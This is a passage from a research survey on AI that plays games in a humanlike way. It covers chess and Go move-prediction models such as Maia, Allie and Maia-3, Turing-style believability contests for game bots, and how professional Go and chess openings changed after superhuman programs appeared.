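Maia's accuracy ranged from 46%, when the 1900 network predicted players rated 1100, to 52.9%, when the same network predicted players in its own rating band. Each network did best on players in or near its own band, usually one band higher. The 1100 network, for example, peaked at 50.8% on players rated around 1200.

By comparison, Stockfish matched 33% to 41% of the human moves, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched at most 46%. Chess sites often make Stockfish beatable by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. This makes it weaker without making its mistakes humanlike. Of the 15 depth limits tested, the deepest generally predicted moves best, even those of weak players.

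All the programs predicted good moves more accurately than bad ones. Maia predicted both better than Leela did, including serious mistakes, which training to win does not teach a program to imitate.

### One network for every level

Separate networks for different rating levels can give erratic predictions. They may predict that players rated 1300 will find the right move in a position, players rated 1400 will miss it, and players rated 1500 will find it. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single network, Maia-2, on 169 million games, with both players' ratings as inputs. They called a model's predictions for a position monotonic if the probability it gave the correct move rose with every step up in rating. Maia-2's predictions were monotonic in 27% of positions, and the original Maia's in 1%.

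Maia-2 reached an average accuracy of 53.3% across three groups of players. Tang and colleagues reported a lead of almost two percentage points over the nearest rival, the Maia 1500 network, which was used for players of every level. Choosing the best of the three Maia networks in the comparison separately for each group would give 52.4% and cut the lead to less than one point. The improvement was clearer in perplexity, which fell from 4.67 for the best Maia network to 4.07. Perplexity is *e* raised to the cross-entropy and can be read as the number of equally likely moves that would leave the same uncertainty.

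Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, treated a game like a text, with moves in place of words. Their program, Allie, also predicts how long a person will think and when a person will resign. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then built Maia-3, which handles the 64 squares of the board as separate inputs and learns how they relate. They compared the programs on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes:

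| Program | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original Maia, network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% |

Maia-2 led the original Maia by only 0.4 points on blitz games. It was at a disadvantage because it had learned from rapid games, in which players have more time.

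Maia-3 takes the seven previous positions as input along with the current one, whereas Maia-2 takes only the current one. Apart from a few rules about repeated positions and castling, earlier moves don't affect which move is best, but they help predict human moves because people form plans and carry them out. Adding this history substantially improved Maia-3's accuracy, and going back further than seven positions brought no significant gain.

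### A claimed gain of 25%

In 2025 Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues claimed a much larger improvement in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*. They encoded textbook opening advice, such as controlling the centre and castling early, as small programs that track how far a player has followed it. A simple statistical model, trained on 5,000 games between players rated 1200 to 1600, used this information to predict moves. It scored 80% to 84%, while a version of Maia retrained on openings scored 47% to 53%.

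These percentages come from different tasks. Maia had to pick the person's move from all the legal ones. The new model judged one move at a time, deciding whether the person had played it, so random guessing would score 50%. If it were right 82% of the time on both played and unplayed moves, then in a position with 30 legal moves it would wrongly accept about five of the 29 that the person did not play. To name the person's move, it would still have to choose among the moves it accepted.

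The researchers noticed this problem and tried a version that estimates how likely each legal move is compared with the others, but they report that it could not match Maia. The textbook features may still help explain why people choose certain openings, but the study provides no evidence of a 25% gain in predicting moves.

### What training to win does to the score

AlphaGo Zero is the best-known example of a program that became stronger without becoming better at predicting human moves. In DeepMind's 2017 experiments, it played much better than a network trained on human games but predicted professionals' moves less accurately.

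AlphaGo Zero never learned from human games, so it had no human style to lose. The comparison shows that strong play differs from human play, but not how much human style a network would lose if it started by imitating people. Leela had no human style to lose either, and its accuracy at predicting human moves rose during self-play training. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested eight versions from different stages of that training, and the best scores of five of them, from weakest to strongest, were 26%, 31%, 37%, 40% and 46%. A program that starts with random moves comes to resemble people simply by learning to play sensibly. But even the strongest version scored several points below a network that had learned from human games.

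Some of the gap exists because many positions have more than one good move. The strongest Leela and the deepest-searching Stockfish picked the same move only 47% of the time, so a program that disagrees with a person in half of all positions doesn't necessarily play in an alien way. Leela agreed with the 1900 Maia network more often, 63% of the time.

KataGo is a very strong open-source Go program trained by self-play. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that in 39.5% of positions, KataGo's preferred move after a search was the one a strong amateur had played. Networks trained on human games have matched human moves much more often. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reports 55%, and *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) reports up to 57.3%,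 about the same as AlphaGo's supervised network.

The KataGo test was harder, however, because it used only positions from the middle of games and left out those where the winner was already clear. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) found that accuracy is lower in the complex middle game than in the opening or near the end. The difference of more than 15 points therefore overstates how far KataGo is from human play.

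### The effect of search

The effect of search is easier to isolate, because researchers can test the same human-trained network with and without it. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave Maia ten steps of tree search, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search shifts the network's choice from the move people usually play towards the one that seems best, including in positions where people usually make mistakes.

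Later results show that this loss is avoidable. Allie searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer, and its accuracy was slightly higher with search, at 55.9%. Monroe and colleagues note that Jacob and colleagues' search, which penalizes moving away from a human policy, also gave slightly better predictions.

Search results can help even more when a model learns how closely human moves agree with them. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) kept Maia-3 fixed and used Stockfish to evaluate its 16 most probable moves. A small added network, trained on human games, then adjusted Maia-3's probabilities based on these evaluations. Accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% for blitz players rated above 3000, but by at most a few tenths of a percentage point for players rated 2500 to 2800. The strongest players calculate well enough to reject many tempting but bad moves, and a network that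 predicts moves without looking ahead cannot always tell which ones they will reject.

Before filtering, 76% to 98% of the data on players above 3000 came from accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules. Stockfish would naturally predict such accounts well. Carlson removed them and found that predictions improved for 91% of the 105 remaining elite players. A few undetected cheaters might inflate the size of this improvement but could not make it so widespread.

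KataGo's developer has also released a network trained to imitate human Go players of a chosen strength and era. KataGo can mix this network's suggestions into its own search to play in a more human style. Carlson used it for a Go version of the experiment and saw the same general pattern as in chess.

### Playing at a given level

An agent meant to play like a 1500-rated person has to win about as often as one and choose similar moves. Zhang and colleagues tested Allie's strength in an online study of 7,483 games against 2,412 people rated 1000 to 2600. The version that varies its search differed from its opponents in strength by an average of 49 Elo points. A player 49 points stronger than an opponent would be expected to score about 57%, compared with 50% between equal players.

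How an agent picks its move from the predicted probabilities affects its strength and the variety of its play. The basic version of Allie draws a move at random in proportion to the probabilities, while another version always plays the most probable move. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier model trained on human games could play above the level of those games when it drew its moves at a low "temperature", a setting that shifts probability toward the likeliest moves. At a temperature of one half, the 40/35/25 mixture becomes about 46/36/18.

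Most players avoid any particular mistake, so the most popular move tends to be better than a typical player's move. Lowering the temperature of an imitation agent can therefore make it stronger and less varied without any reinforcement learning. Move-matching accuracy would not reflect this change, because the most probable move stays the same.

### Models of individual players

A network for a rating band predicts how players at that level tend to move. To imitate one person, researchers adapt such a network to that person's games. According to Carlson's review of earlier work, doing this with Maia added 4 to 5 points of accuracy, but it took at least 5,000 games per player and did not work with about 1,000. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes Maia4All, which can model a new player from about 20 games. It first learns from "prototype" players with long records, then starts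 its model of the new player from the prototypes they most resemble.

Knowing who is playing helps much less among the best players. Carlson gave each player 32 adjustable numbers, which added only 0.2 points for those rated above 3000.

*Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) modelled eight elite grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Hanna kept games between the eight out of training to check later whether the models reproduced them. One method replaced the rating input with a learned set of numbers for each player. Another adjusted the probabilities of the five most likely moves. With both methods, each player's own model predicted that player's moves better than the other seven models did. But cross-entropy improved by less than 0.01 nats over a generic elite model, so a move to which the generic model gave a 40% chance would typically get about 40.4%.

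The differences were easier to see in the openings. Hanna let the models play 10,000 games for each pair of grandmasters and compared the openings with those in 1,609 real games. He measured the difference by total variation distance, the share of games that would need a different opening for the two sets to match. Adjusting the five most likely moves reduced the distance from 0.55 to 0.44. He then tried all 40,320 ways of assigning the eight models to the eight players, and the correct assignment fitted best.

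Part of the reduction may be due to chance, since each pair had only 25 to 131 real games. In simulations of this effect, the distance also fell, by about half as much. But the result for the correct assignment is hard to explain by chance. An individual's style can apparently show in the choice of opening even when it is almost invisible in an average over all moves. The Maia tests mostly leave out openings.

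Hanna's models also had to avoid weak moves that a grandmaster would rarely play. Before drawing a move, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(−2c), where c is how much worse the move is than the best of the five candidates, in pawns, as estimated by Stockfish. A move that is one pawn worse keeps about 14% of its original weight. This has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty with human probabilities as the reference, so it improves play while preserving the proportions between equally good moves.

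### Measuring style instead of moves

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that move-matching accuracy is the wrong target for imitating a person's style. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. To compare styles, they placed every move on a two-dimensional map, with moves that change the board in similar ways close together. They then divided the map into a 15 × 15 grid and counted the moves in each cell. Their score ranges from zero, when a model's moves are distributed over the grid exactly like the player's, to one, when the two distributions do not overlap.

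| | Accuracy | Distance from the player's style |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-2 | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Adapted to each player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Adapted, with search | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own other games | | 0.046 |

With search, the models matched far fewer moves but seemed closer in style. The researchers warn that search may simply spread the moves more evenly over the grid. This is plausible because the models without search always played their most probable move, so their choices varied less than a person's. Drawing moves at random from the same probabilities would also have spread them out, but the experiment did not test this. The 26% accuracy with search is also well below what Stockfish achieved on ordinary players, so it is doubtful that this version captured how these grandmasters played.

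### How predictable are people?

No model can reach 100% accuracy, because people choose different moves in the same position. Tang and colleagues point out that even one player will not always make the same move when a position recurs. The highest possible accuracy is the share of players who make the most popular move, averaged over all positions. It was 40% in the example with moves A, B and C. Measuring it directly would require many similar players to face the same position, which happens mainly in openings.

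Maddison and colleagues report that their Go network predicted human moves with 55% accuracy, matching a human player ranked 6 dan, a strong amateur level. Later networks did slightly better.

In chess, larger networks now bring only small gains. Increasing Maia-3 from 5 million to 79 million parameters added 1.7 points. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size made little difference and that the number of available human games was the main constraint. Models that work from the position, its recent history and the players' ratings may therefore be close to their limit. But engine evaluations added six points for the strongest players, so some choices that had looked random were the result of calculation.

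Predictability also depends on the position. If only one move is good, such as recapturing a piece, most people find it. When several moves are reasonable, models can usually narrow down the options but not pick the one a person will choose. Hanna's base model ranked the grandmaster's move in its top five 95% of the time, and Carlson found that Maia-3's top 16 included the move played in 99.7% of positions for players above 3000. Go moves are harder to narrow down. The 2014 network in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* sometimes ranked an expert's move below its top 40.

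## Asking people whether a player is human

Move-matching accuracy is of little use in shooting and platform games, because players steer continuously and two people almost never press the same keys at the same moments. Researchers therefore often show people some gameplay and ask whether a person or a program produced it. These believability tests are modelled on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell them apart.

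### Opponents and spectators

The judge can be a spectator or an opponent in the game, and an opponent can set traps. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) describes a contest in which one judge found a way to evade his pursuers on one map. The human players worked out what he was doing and found a counter, but the bots (players controlled by a program) did not.

*The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship* (Shaker, Togelius and colleagues, 2013) used spectators as judges, partly because judging distracts someone who is also playing. Spectators can give a video their full attention and replay it, but they cannot test how the player reacts to something unexpected.

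What counts as passing depends on the question judges are asked. If they must pick the human from a pair, they should pick a perfect imitation half the time, so the target is 50%. If they may call every player human, real people could in principle score 100%. Hingston therefore required the top rating from four of five judges. In such tests, it is also important to know how real people score with the same judges.

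### What a 50% result is worth

Suppose judges can tell an agent from a person in 70% of pairs. In a short test they will still quite often do no better than a coin:

| Pairs judged | Probability that the judges get half or fewer right |
|---|---|
| 6 | 26% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 20 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.2% |

A developer who runs ten pairs and sees five correct guesses has therefore learned little. Even 50 correct guesses out of 100 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. If an agent passes whenever judges are not clearly better than chance, a smaller test is easier to pass. The table also assumes every pair is new. If ten judges watch the same two videos, one unusual video can mislead them all.

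### Shooting at bots and people

Hingston's contest, the BotPrize, began in 2008 and used *Unreal Tournament 2004*, a multiplayer 3D shooting game. In the first final, each of five judges played five ten-minute matches, always against one person and one bot. The organisers disabled chat, gave all players random names and the same appearance, and cut weapon damage to a fifth to give the judges more time to watch. The judges rated each opponent on a five-step scale that ended in "this player is human". Three of the five people passed and none of the five bots did, although two of the bots convinced two judges each.

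One of those two, ISC, used reinforcement learning to choose between exploring, collecting items, escaping and fighting, but its programmers had written how it behaved in each of these modes. ISC scored more kills than any other player in the final, human or bot, but ranked eighth of ten for humanness. One judge noted that it usually jumped on the spot and never missed with weapons that hit instantly.

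By 2012 each player carried a "judging gun" for tagging others as human or bot, and a bot had to be tagged as human more than 50% of the time to win the main prize. Two bots passed 50% for the first time, MirrorBot with 52.2% and UT^2 with 51.9%. Human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing's Centenary* (2012).

These percentages come from few judgments. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *BotPrize 2012 Champion* reports 27 for their own bot, UT^2, and 23 for MirrorBot, which works out to 14 and 12 human tags. With one fewer tag, each bot would have missed the 50% mark. A result of 14 out of 27 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 34% to 69%. If judges tagged UT^2 as human 40% of the time, the same rate as for real people, it would still get 14 or more human tags about one time in seven. The contest is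 fair evidence that the two bots did about as well as people, but weak evidence that they did better.

The human players' low score is also a reason to doubt the test. In *UT^2* (2012), a set of slides on the contests up to 2011, Schrum and colleagues note that judges did not rate people as very human in those years either, and ask whether judging changes the game. A player busy deciding whom to tag may not move and fight as usual.

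The makers of UT^2 evolved its fighting style by changing a network at random many times and keeping the versions that scored best. Like reinforcement learning, this rewards whatever works. One of them told TechSpot, in *Custom UT2004 bots are more human than real-life players*, that a bot whose only goal is to eliminate enemies will evolve towards perfect aim, which is not very human. The team therefore made the bot's shots less accurate during fast movement and at long range, and let it evolve within those limits. They also penalized collisions with walls and had the bot replay recorded human paths when it explored or got stuck. *MirrorBot* describes a bot of the same name that imitated the other players it met.

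### Mario in a hurry

Shaker and colleagues recorded three bots and two people playing a clone of *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the player runs and jumps from left to right through a level. They showed each of 73 spectators two pairs of videos, about a minute per video, and asked who played more like a human. Spectators could also answer "both equally" or "none of them".

| Player | Times shown | Chosen as more human-like | Share |
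|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human | 45 | 27 | 60% |
| VLS, a hand-designed bot | 68 | 34 | 50% |
| Expert human | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| TomAgent, a rule-based bot | 54 | 16 | 30% |
| WSU-Mario-CAT, a network trained mainly to finish levels | 65 | 6 | 9% |

The network trained to finish levels came last by a wide margin. It ran to the right most of the time, ducked when there was nothing to avoid and collected few coins. Unlike the bots, people sometimes stood still, apparently to think. The designers of VLS had asked 30 people to compare its play with a recording of a person, on points such as collecting coins and crossing gaps, and adjusted seven settings to match the person's play.

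The expert's score did not differ significantly from that of VLS or TomAgent, and a program that imitated the expert perfectly would have scored lower than one that imitated the novice. Spectators seem to have taken skill as a sign of a machine, although one expert and one novice are too few to be sure.

### Agents that reach the goal and still stand out

In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) at Microsoft and the game studio Ninja Theory used reinforcement learning to train two agents to run to one of 16 places on a large game map. The reward was a bonus for getting closer, +1 for arriving, −1 for dying and −0.01 for every step. A "symbolic" agent received only numbers, such as the direction of the goal, while a "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were. Both learned to reach the goal reliably.

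Sixty Microsoft employees then watched pairs of videos and chose the one more likely to show a human player. They picked the real person 84% of the time against the hybrid agent and 77% against the symbolic one, so reaching the goal quickly was not enough to make an agent look human.

The judges also compared the two agents directly, and most found the hybrid one more human-like, even though it was easier to tell apart from a person. That difference (84% against 77%) is small and comes from two different groups of judges, so it may be chance. But the groups also differed in how often they preferred the hybrid agent (78% against 62%), and Devlin and colleagues suspect that judgments of humanness depend on what else the judge has seen.

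Two years later, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023), in *Navigates Like Me*, examined which behaviors revealed that these agents weren't human. The agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, often ran into walls, and sometimes moved unexpectedly slowly. The researchers gave a new version of the hybrid agent a penalty for each habit, for example −0.05 for hitting a wall. They also let it turn by finer angles. The older agents could turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees, so they could hardly run in a smooth curve.

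All three agents took about 12 seconds to reach the goal. Each judge saw six pairs, a person and an agent in each, and chose the video that showed more human-like movement:

| Agent | Judges | Correct guesses of the median judge |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% |
| Hybrid with penalties and finer turns | 92 | 50% |

Milani and colleagues count an agent as passing if the 95% confidence interval for the median includes 50%, and only the new agent passed. With 92 judges, this is much stronger evidence than the BotPrize result. But every judge saw the same six pairs, so the result rests on six short videos of the agent. The median is also a coarse measure for scores out of six. If every judge had a 55% chance of guessing right each time, the median judge would still be expected to get three right. Because the researchers changed the penalties and turning angles together,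 the experiment does not show which mattered more.

These penalties need no human recordings, but someone has to notice each unnatural habit first. Fighting or playing in a team involves many more such habits than running to a target. Milani and colleagues note that agents that beat world champions behaved so unusually that teams mixing them with people were far less successful.

Bots can instead be trained to imitate people. Hingston reviews an earlier experiment in which people who played against both scripted bots and bots trained on recorded human play found the trained ones more human-like and more fun. In another experiment, spectators rated imitation-trained bots just as believable as people. Neither experiment then trained the bots to win, so neither shows how much of their human style would have survived that training. None of these contests or experiments tested whether a KL penalty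 for departing from a human policy makes an agent look more human to judges.

### Judging Minecraft players

Some tasks, such as building a house in the style of the surrounding village in Minecraft, have no obvious score. For the BASALT contests, the organisers described four tasks in words, and people judged the results. *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the three winning teams performed about equally well with very different methods, though the methods did well on different tasks. In 2022, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), teams could start from the network pretrained on Minecraft videos, so their agents could already move around and explore.

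*BEDD* (2023) describes the 2022 judging. Online workers with at least five hours of Minecraft experience watched two players attempt the same task from the same starting point. They chose which player was better overall and, separately, which appeared more human-like. The organisers used the TrueSkill rating system, which tracks how uncertain each rating is, and selected the pairs that would reduce the uncertainty most.

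Asking both questions makes sense because ISC and the Mario network show that success and human-likeness can differ greatly. But a judge who answers both about the same video may let one answer influence the other.

### What judges look for

The judges in the navigation experiments explained their choices in writing. Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of these answers and found that judges mostly mentioned smooth movement, attention to the surroundings and a clear sense of purpose. Smoothness accounted for about half of the reasons judges gave for calling a player less human-like.

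Judges disagreed, though, about what smooth movement meant. Those who were right on at least five of six pairs more often took it as a sign of a person. The others more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected a program to move perfectly. One judge took a bump into a wall as a sign of a person, since people get distracted and look away. Experience with video games did not predict who guessed well.

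The BotPrize judges made similar mistakes. One of them marked a human player down for running "in perfect circles" around him. Judges often took predictability as a sign of a bot and were often wrong, while bot makers fooled them by adding deliberate errors and random behaviour. An agent can therefore be rated more human by avoiding the behaviour judges expect from machines, without playing more like a person.

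Most of the reliable signs that a player is an agent concern control, such as jerky turns and perfect aim. AlphaStar's controls also gave it away on the ladder. Judges can learn little about strategy from a video of a few seconds or a minute. If an agent took the same route to the goal in every game, or always opened with the same attack, a spectator who saw it play once could not tell. To detect that an agent has lost strategies, judges would have to see many of its games.

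### Replacing the judges

Human judges are too slow and expensive to consult after every round of training, so researchers have looked for automatic substitutes. According to *Adaptive Shooting for Bots in First Person Shooter Games Using Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one group working on the BotPrize averaged several statistics of a player's behaviour into a single number and obtained ratings similar to the judges'. *Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (2022) notes that hand-made measures, such as counting collisions, miss the finer details of human movement.

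Devlin and colleagues trained six neural networks to tell recordings of people from recordings of agents. On new recordings, the best two were right 85% of the time and the worst 58%. Most human judges had correctly identified the person in every pair of one human and one agent recording, so these figures also measure agreement with the judges. But when the networks chose which of two agents looked more human, their choices matched the judges' poorly. Developers need this comparison most, because it would show whether a new version of an agent has improved.

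The two best networks received only the player's position on the map over time, while the judges watched video. The networks may have learned to recognise some quirk of these particular agents, such as the spacing of their steps, that has little to do with what people perceive as human. The human recordings used for training also came from only four players.

Devlin and colleagues advise against using such a network directly as a reward. An agent trained to maximise a fixed network's score can learn to exploit the network's mistakes and score highly for behaviour that people would not find human.

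## How professional play changed after superhuman programs

Human play has changed too, although tests of human-likeness treat it as fixed. Since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, Go professionals have routinely trained with very strong programs, as chess players had already done for years. If everyone studies with similar programs, human play could become less varied as well.

How professional play changed depends on what researchers measure. Move quality is how highly a strong program rates a player's moves. Novelty is how often players depart from sequences known from earlier games. Diversity is how evenly the games of one period are spread over different openings.

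Suppose professionals use three openings, A, B and C. Programs then show that two neglected ones, D and E, are at least as good. Players experiment with both, and after some years most of them settle on D:

| Period | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy | Effective number of openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programs | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 1.49 bits | 2.8 |
| Soon after | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 15% | 2.23 bits | 4.7 |
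| Years later | 15% | 5% | 0% | 70% | 10% | 1.32 bits | 2.5 |

The effective number is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. Like perplexity, it is the equivalent number of equally likely choices. A researcher would find a sharp rise in variety by comparing the top two rows, but a slight narrowing by comparing the top and bottom rows. Novelty also peaks early, because D stops being new once enough people have played it. Quality may rise throughout if D is the best of the five.

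### Better moves in Go, and who made them

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, review several studies of professional Go. In one of them, the quality of professionals' moves stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. The gain in quality exceeded half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

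Many things changed in Go during those years, so the timing alone doesn't prove that programs caused the improvement. Minkyu Shin and colleagues compared players who had access to the new program with Korean players who were serving in the army and had no access. Only the players with access improved significantly. A general trend in the game is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have affected both groups. However, army service could also have limited the soldiers' practice in other ways, and the lack of a significant effect in a small group is weak evidence that there was no effect.

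In a 2023 study, Shin's team found that professionals played many more new opening moves between 2018 and 2021, and that novelty was associated with better decisions. The researchers argue that players did more than copy the programs. The findings fit that view but don't establish it, because a professional who memorises a program's unusual move and plays it in a tournament also produces a move that no human has played before. The opponent then has to reply in an unfamiliar position, which may lead to another new move. Counting new moves therefore can't distinguish invention from copying, and play would improve with either.

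### Four centuries of openings

Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied diversity over a much longer period, using 118,348 professional games from 1600 to 2024, none of which involved a superhuman program. He classified each game by its first two moves, one by each player, and counted rotated and mirrored versions of an opening as the same. The players used 256 different openings, but the eight most common accounted for 90% of the games.

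Beheim calculated the effective number of openings in each period. A period with more games will usually contain more rare openings, so he repeatedly drew 100 games at random from each period and averaged the results. He also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the opening shares changed from one period to the next. The divergence is zero when the shares stay the same.

Diversity reached a recent peak in the early 1980s and then fell for decades. Around 1985, an opening in which both players start on the 4-4 points of neighbouring corners became very popular and displaced many rarer ones. Diversity reached a low in 1996 and its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's match. It rose moderately when the superhuman programs arrived. The divergence rose sharply in 2018 and then returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Moves three to five show the same pattern.

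The programs therefore caused a short burst of change but did not start the narrowing. Beheim compares the burst with the early 1930s, when young professionals such as Go Seigen tried radically new openings, and finds the recent burst much smaller. He also mapped games by how similar their first 50 moves were. After AlphaGo, existing clusters of openings grew a little, but no new ones formed.

Programs have changed many standard sequences that players follow after the opening moves in the corners, and a classification by two moves misses most of these changes. Beheim's diagrams of the first seven moves show some narrowing: the number of common continuations of the popular 4-4 opening grew strongly in the internet era and shrank after the programs arrived. Diversity could thus rise in the choice of opening while falling in how players continued it.

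The divergence can also return to its old level without players returning to their old habits, because it measures only how fast play is changing. If the bottom row of the example repeats every year, the divergence from one year to the next is zero, even though most games now begin with an opening that nobody used before the programs.

### What else narrowed the openings

Online Go servers appeared in the early 1990s, and large databases of game records followed. A professional in Seoul could then study recent games from Tokyo, and a good new idea could spread or be refuted within weeks. Beheim used records of who played whom to find groups of players in close contact. As diversity declined, many small groups were replaced by a few very large ones. Diversity was highest when there were about half as many players as there are now, and lowest when there were the most players.

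Players also converged on the advice of a single authority long before they had programs. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the most admired players of the century, criticised White's eighth move in a popular opening. Professionals soon stopped playing the move, even though it had a respectable win rate. A program that millions consult can have the same effect on many more moves.

Rule changes also make shifts in professional play harder to interpret. Black has an advantage from moving first, so White receives compensation points called *komi*. Komi became standard in the 1950s and later rose from 4.5 to 5.5 and then 6.5 points. With a larger komi, Black must play less defensively, and an opening that suited the old rule may no longer be good enough.

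*Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) reasonably concludes that anyone who blames AI for convergence must separate the effect of the program from that of the networks through which it reached the players. The Korean army comparison does this for move quality, but no similar comparison supports the claims about diversity in professional Go.

### Playing more like the programs

Players may come to play more like the programs even if the number of openings hardly changes. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis that replayed 300 years of human games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The program's choices matched the human moves more often over time, and the agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. Here move-matching accuracy tracks changes in human play, because the program stays the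 same.

The slow rise before 2017 can't be due to copying, because no such program existed. It presumably happened because players were getting better, and better players agree more often on obvious good moves. The steep rise afterwards is harder to explain without the programs, especially given the army comparison.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, compared professionals' style with that of programs in games from 1980 to 2026. They measured "tension", meaning how strongly unsettled areas of the board depend on each other. The calculation has three steps:

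1. The program KataGo estimates which player will end up owning each point on the board.
2. The researchers place a stone on a random empty point and record how the estimates change for each group of stones and each contested area. They repeat this with several random stones.
3. They link groups and areas whose estimates shift together, with stronger links for those that lie close to each other, and calculate the largest eigenvalue of the resulting network.

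The eigenvalue is large when many parts of the board are linked. If four groups form two separate pairs, each joined by a link of strength *w*, the eigenvalue is *w*. If all four are linked to one another with the same strength, it is 3*w*.

Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. After 2016, tension in professional games came close to that in games by Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, though Leela Zero's was still slightly higher in the middle of the game. Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players learned from AI to leave more of the board unsettled.

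The timing weakens this conclusion. The researchers point out that the rise began soon after the first Go programs based on tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But these programs were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them. The growth of online play and databases fits the early part of the rise at least as well. The peak after AlphaGo is better evidence that programs influenced professional play.

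General improvement doesn't seem to explain the rise in tension, because tension falls with skill among amateurs. Beginners create a lot of it through messy close fights. That trend may not continue among professionals, however. Professionals also haven't generally become more like the programs in simpler habits. They play slightly closer to the previous move than their predecessors did, and more often in contact with enemy stones. Programs in computer tournaments play farther away and make contact less often, although Leela Zero is similar to humans in both respects.

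Tension is an average over many games, so it can't show whether professionals have become more alike. They could all play with more tension but in different ways.

Cerioli and colleagues also counted mistakes in games that were still close. Professionals after 2016 made almost no serious errors in their first 40 moves, but their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% in the middle of the game and approached 15% near move 180. The programs' rate stayed low throughout. This pattern would fit with players memorising much of what programs recommend in the opening but having to work out later moves themselves. The researchers did not run the same count on games from before 2016, so the results don't show how much of the accuracy in the opening came from programs.

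### Chess

Chess programs overtook the best humans about twenty years before Go programs did. Beheim notes that human skill rose after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, especially among young players in the early 2000s. Later programs, including Stockfish and AlphaZero, did not clearly disrupt play, and openings changed gradually.

*Large-scale Analysis of Chess Games with Chess Engines* (2016) shows no sign of a collapse in the variety of first moves. Their shares fluctuated from 1900 to 1960, then stayed fairly stable up to 2015. Four moves dominate: advancing the king's pawn two squares, advancing the queen's pawn two squares, advancing the pawn in front of the queenside bishop, and bringing out the kingside knight. White's share of wins fell steadily over the years. This is consistent with better preparation by Black, but it could mean more draws or more wins for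 Black. The collection also changed. Before the 1950s, people mostly recorded games they found interesting, while amateurs now routinely share theirs.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared the first moves humans have played over time with those AlphaZero played during training. The entropy of human first moves rose over five centuries, because nearly all the oldest recorded games began with the king's pawn and players later added alternatives. AlphaZero's entropy fell from 4.32 bits, where all 20 legal first moves are equally likely, to about 2.8 to 3.0 bits. The trends differ mostly because people began with mostly one move and AlphaZero began with random play. Both ended up favouring the same few moves in roughly similar proportions.

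First moves show little about the effects of preparation, since professionals know many openings far beyond move one. Players could divide their games evenly among four first moves and still follow just one memorised line after each. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) therefore measured AlphaZero's entropy over the first 20 moves, counting each side's moves separately. AlphaZero strongly preferred the Berlin Defence, a solid reply to one of White's main openings. Human experts also regard this defence as very reliable. Strong players have a good reason to choose a defence that almost forces a nearly equal game, whether or not they have studied with a program.

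The best evidence that studying with a program narrows chess openings comes from ordinary players. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) used data on 52,000 people who played on Lichess over more than five years. After a game, players can ask a program to show their mistakes and the best moves. As a group, those who had used this feature more played less diverse openings. They were also more likely to repeat an opening from their previous five games, and this effect was stronger among better players.

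People who like a narrow set of openings may simply use the analysis more. To address this, Riedl and Bogert examined 42 updates to the site, 24 of which concerned the analysis feature. They compared the diversity of openings in the 15 days before and after each update:

| Event | Change in diversity, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Updates to the analysis feature | −0.14 |
| Other updates | +0.19 |
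| Random dates without an update | −0.06 (not significant) |

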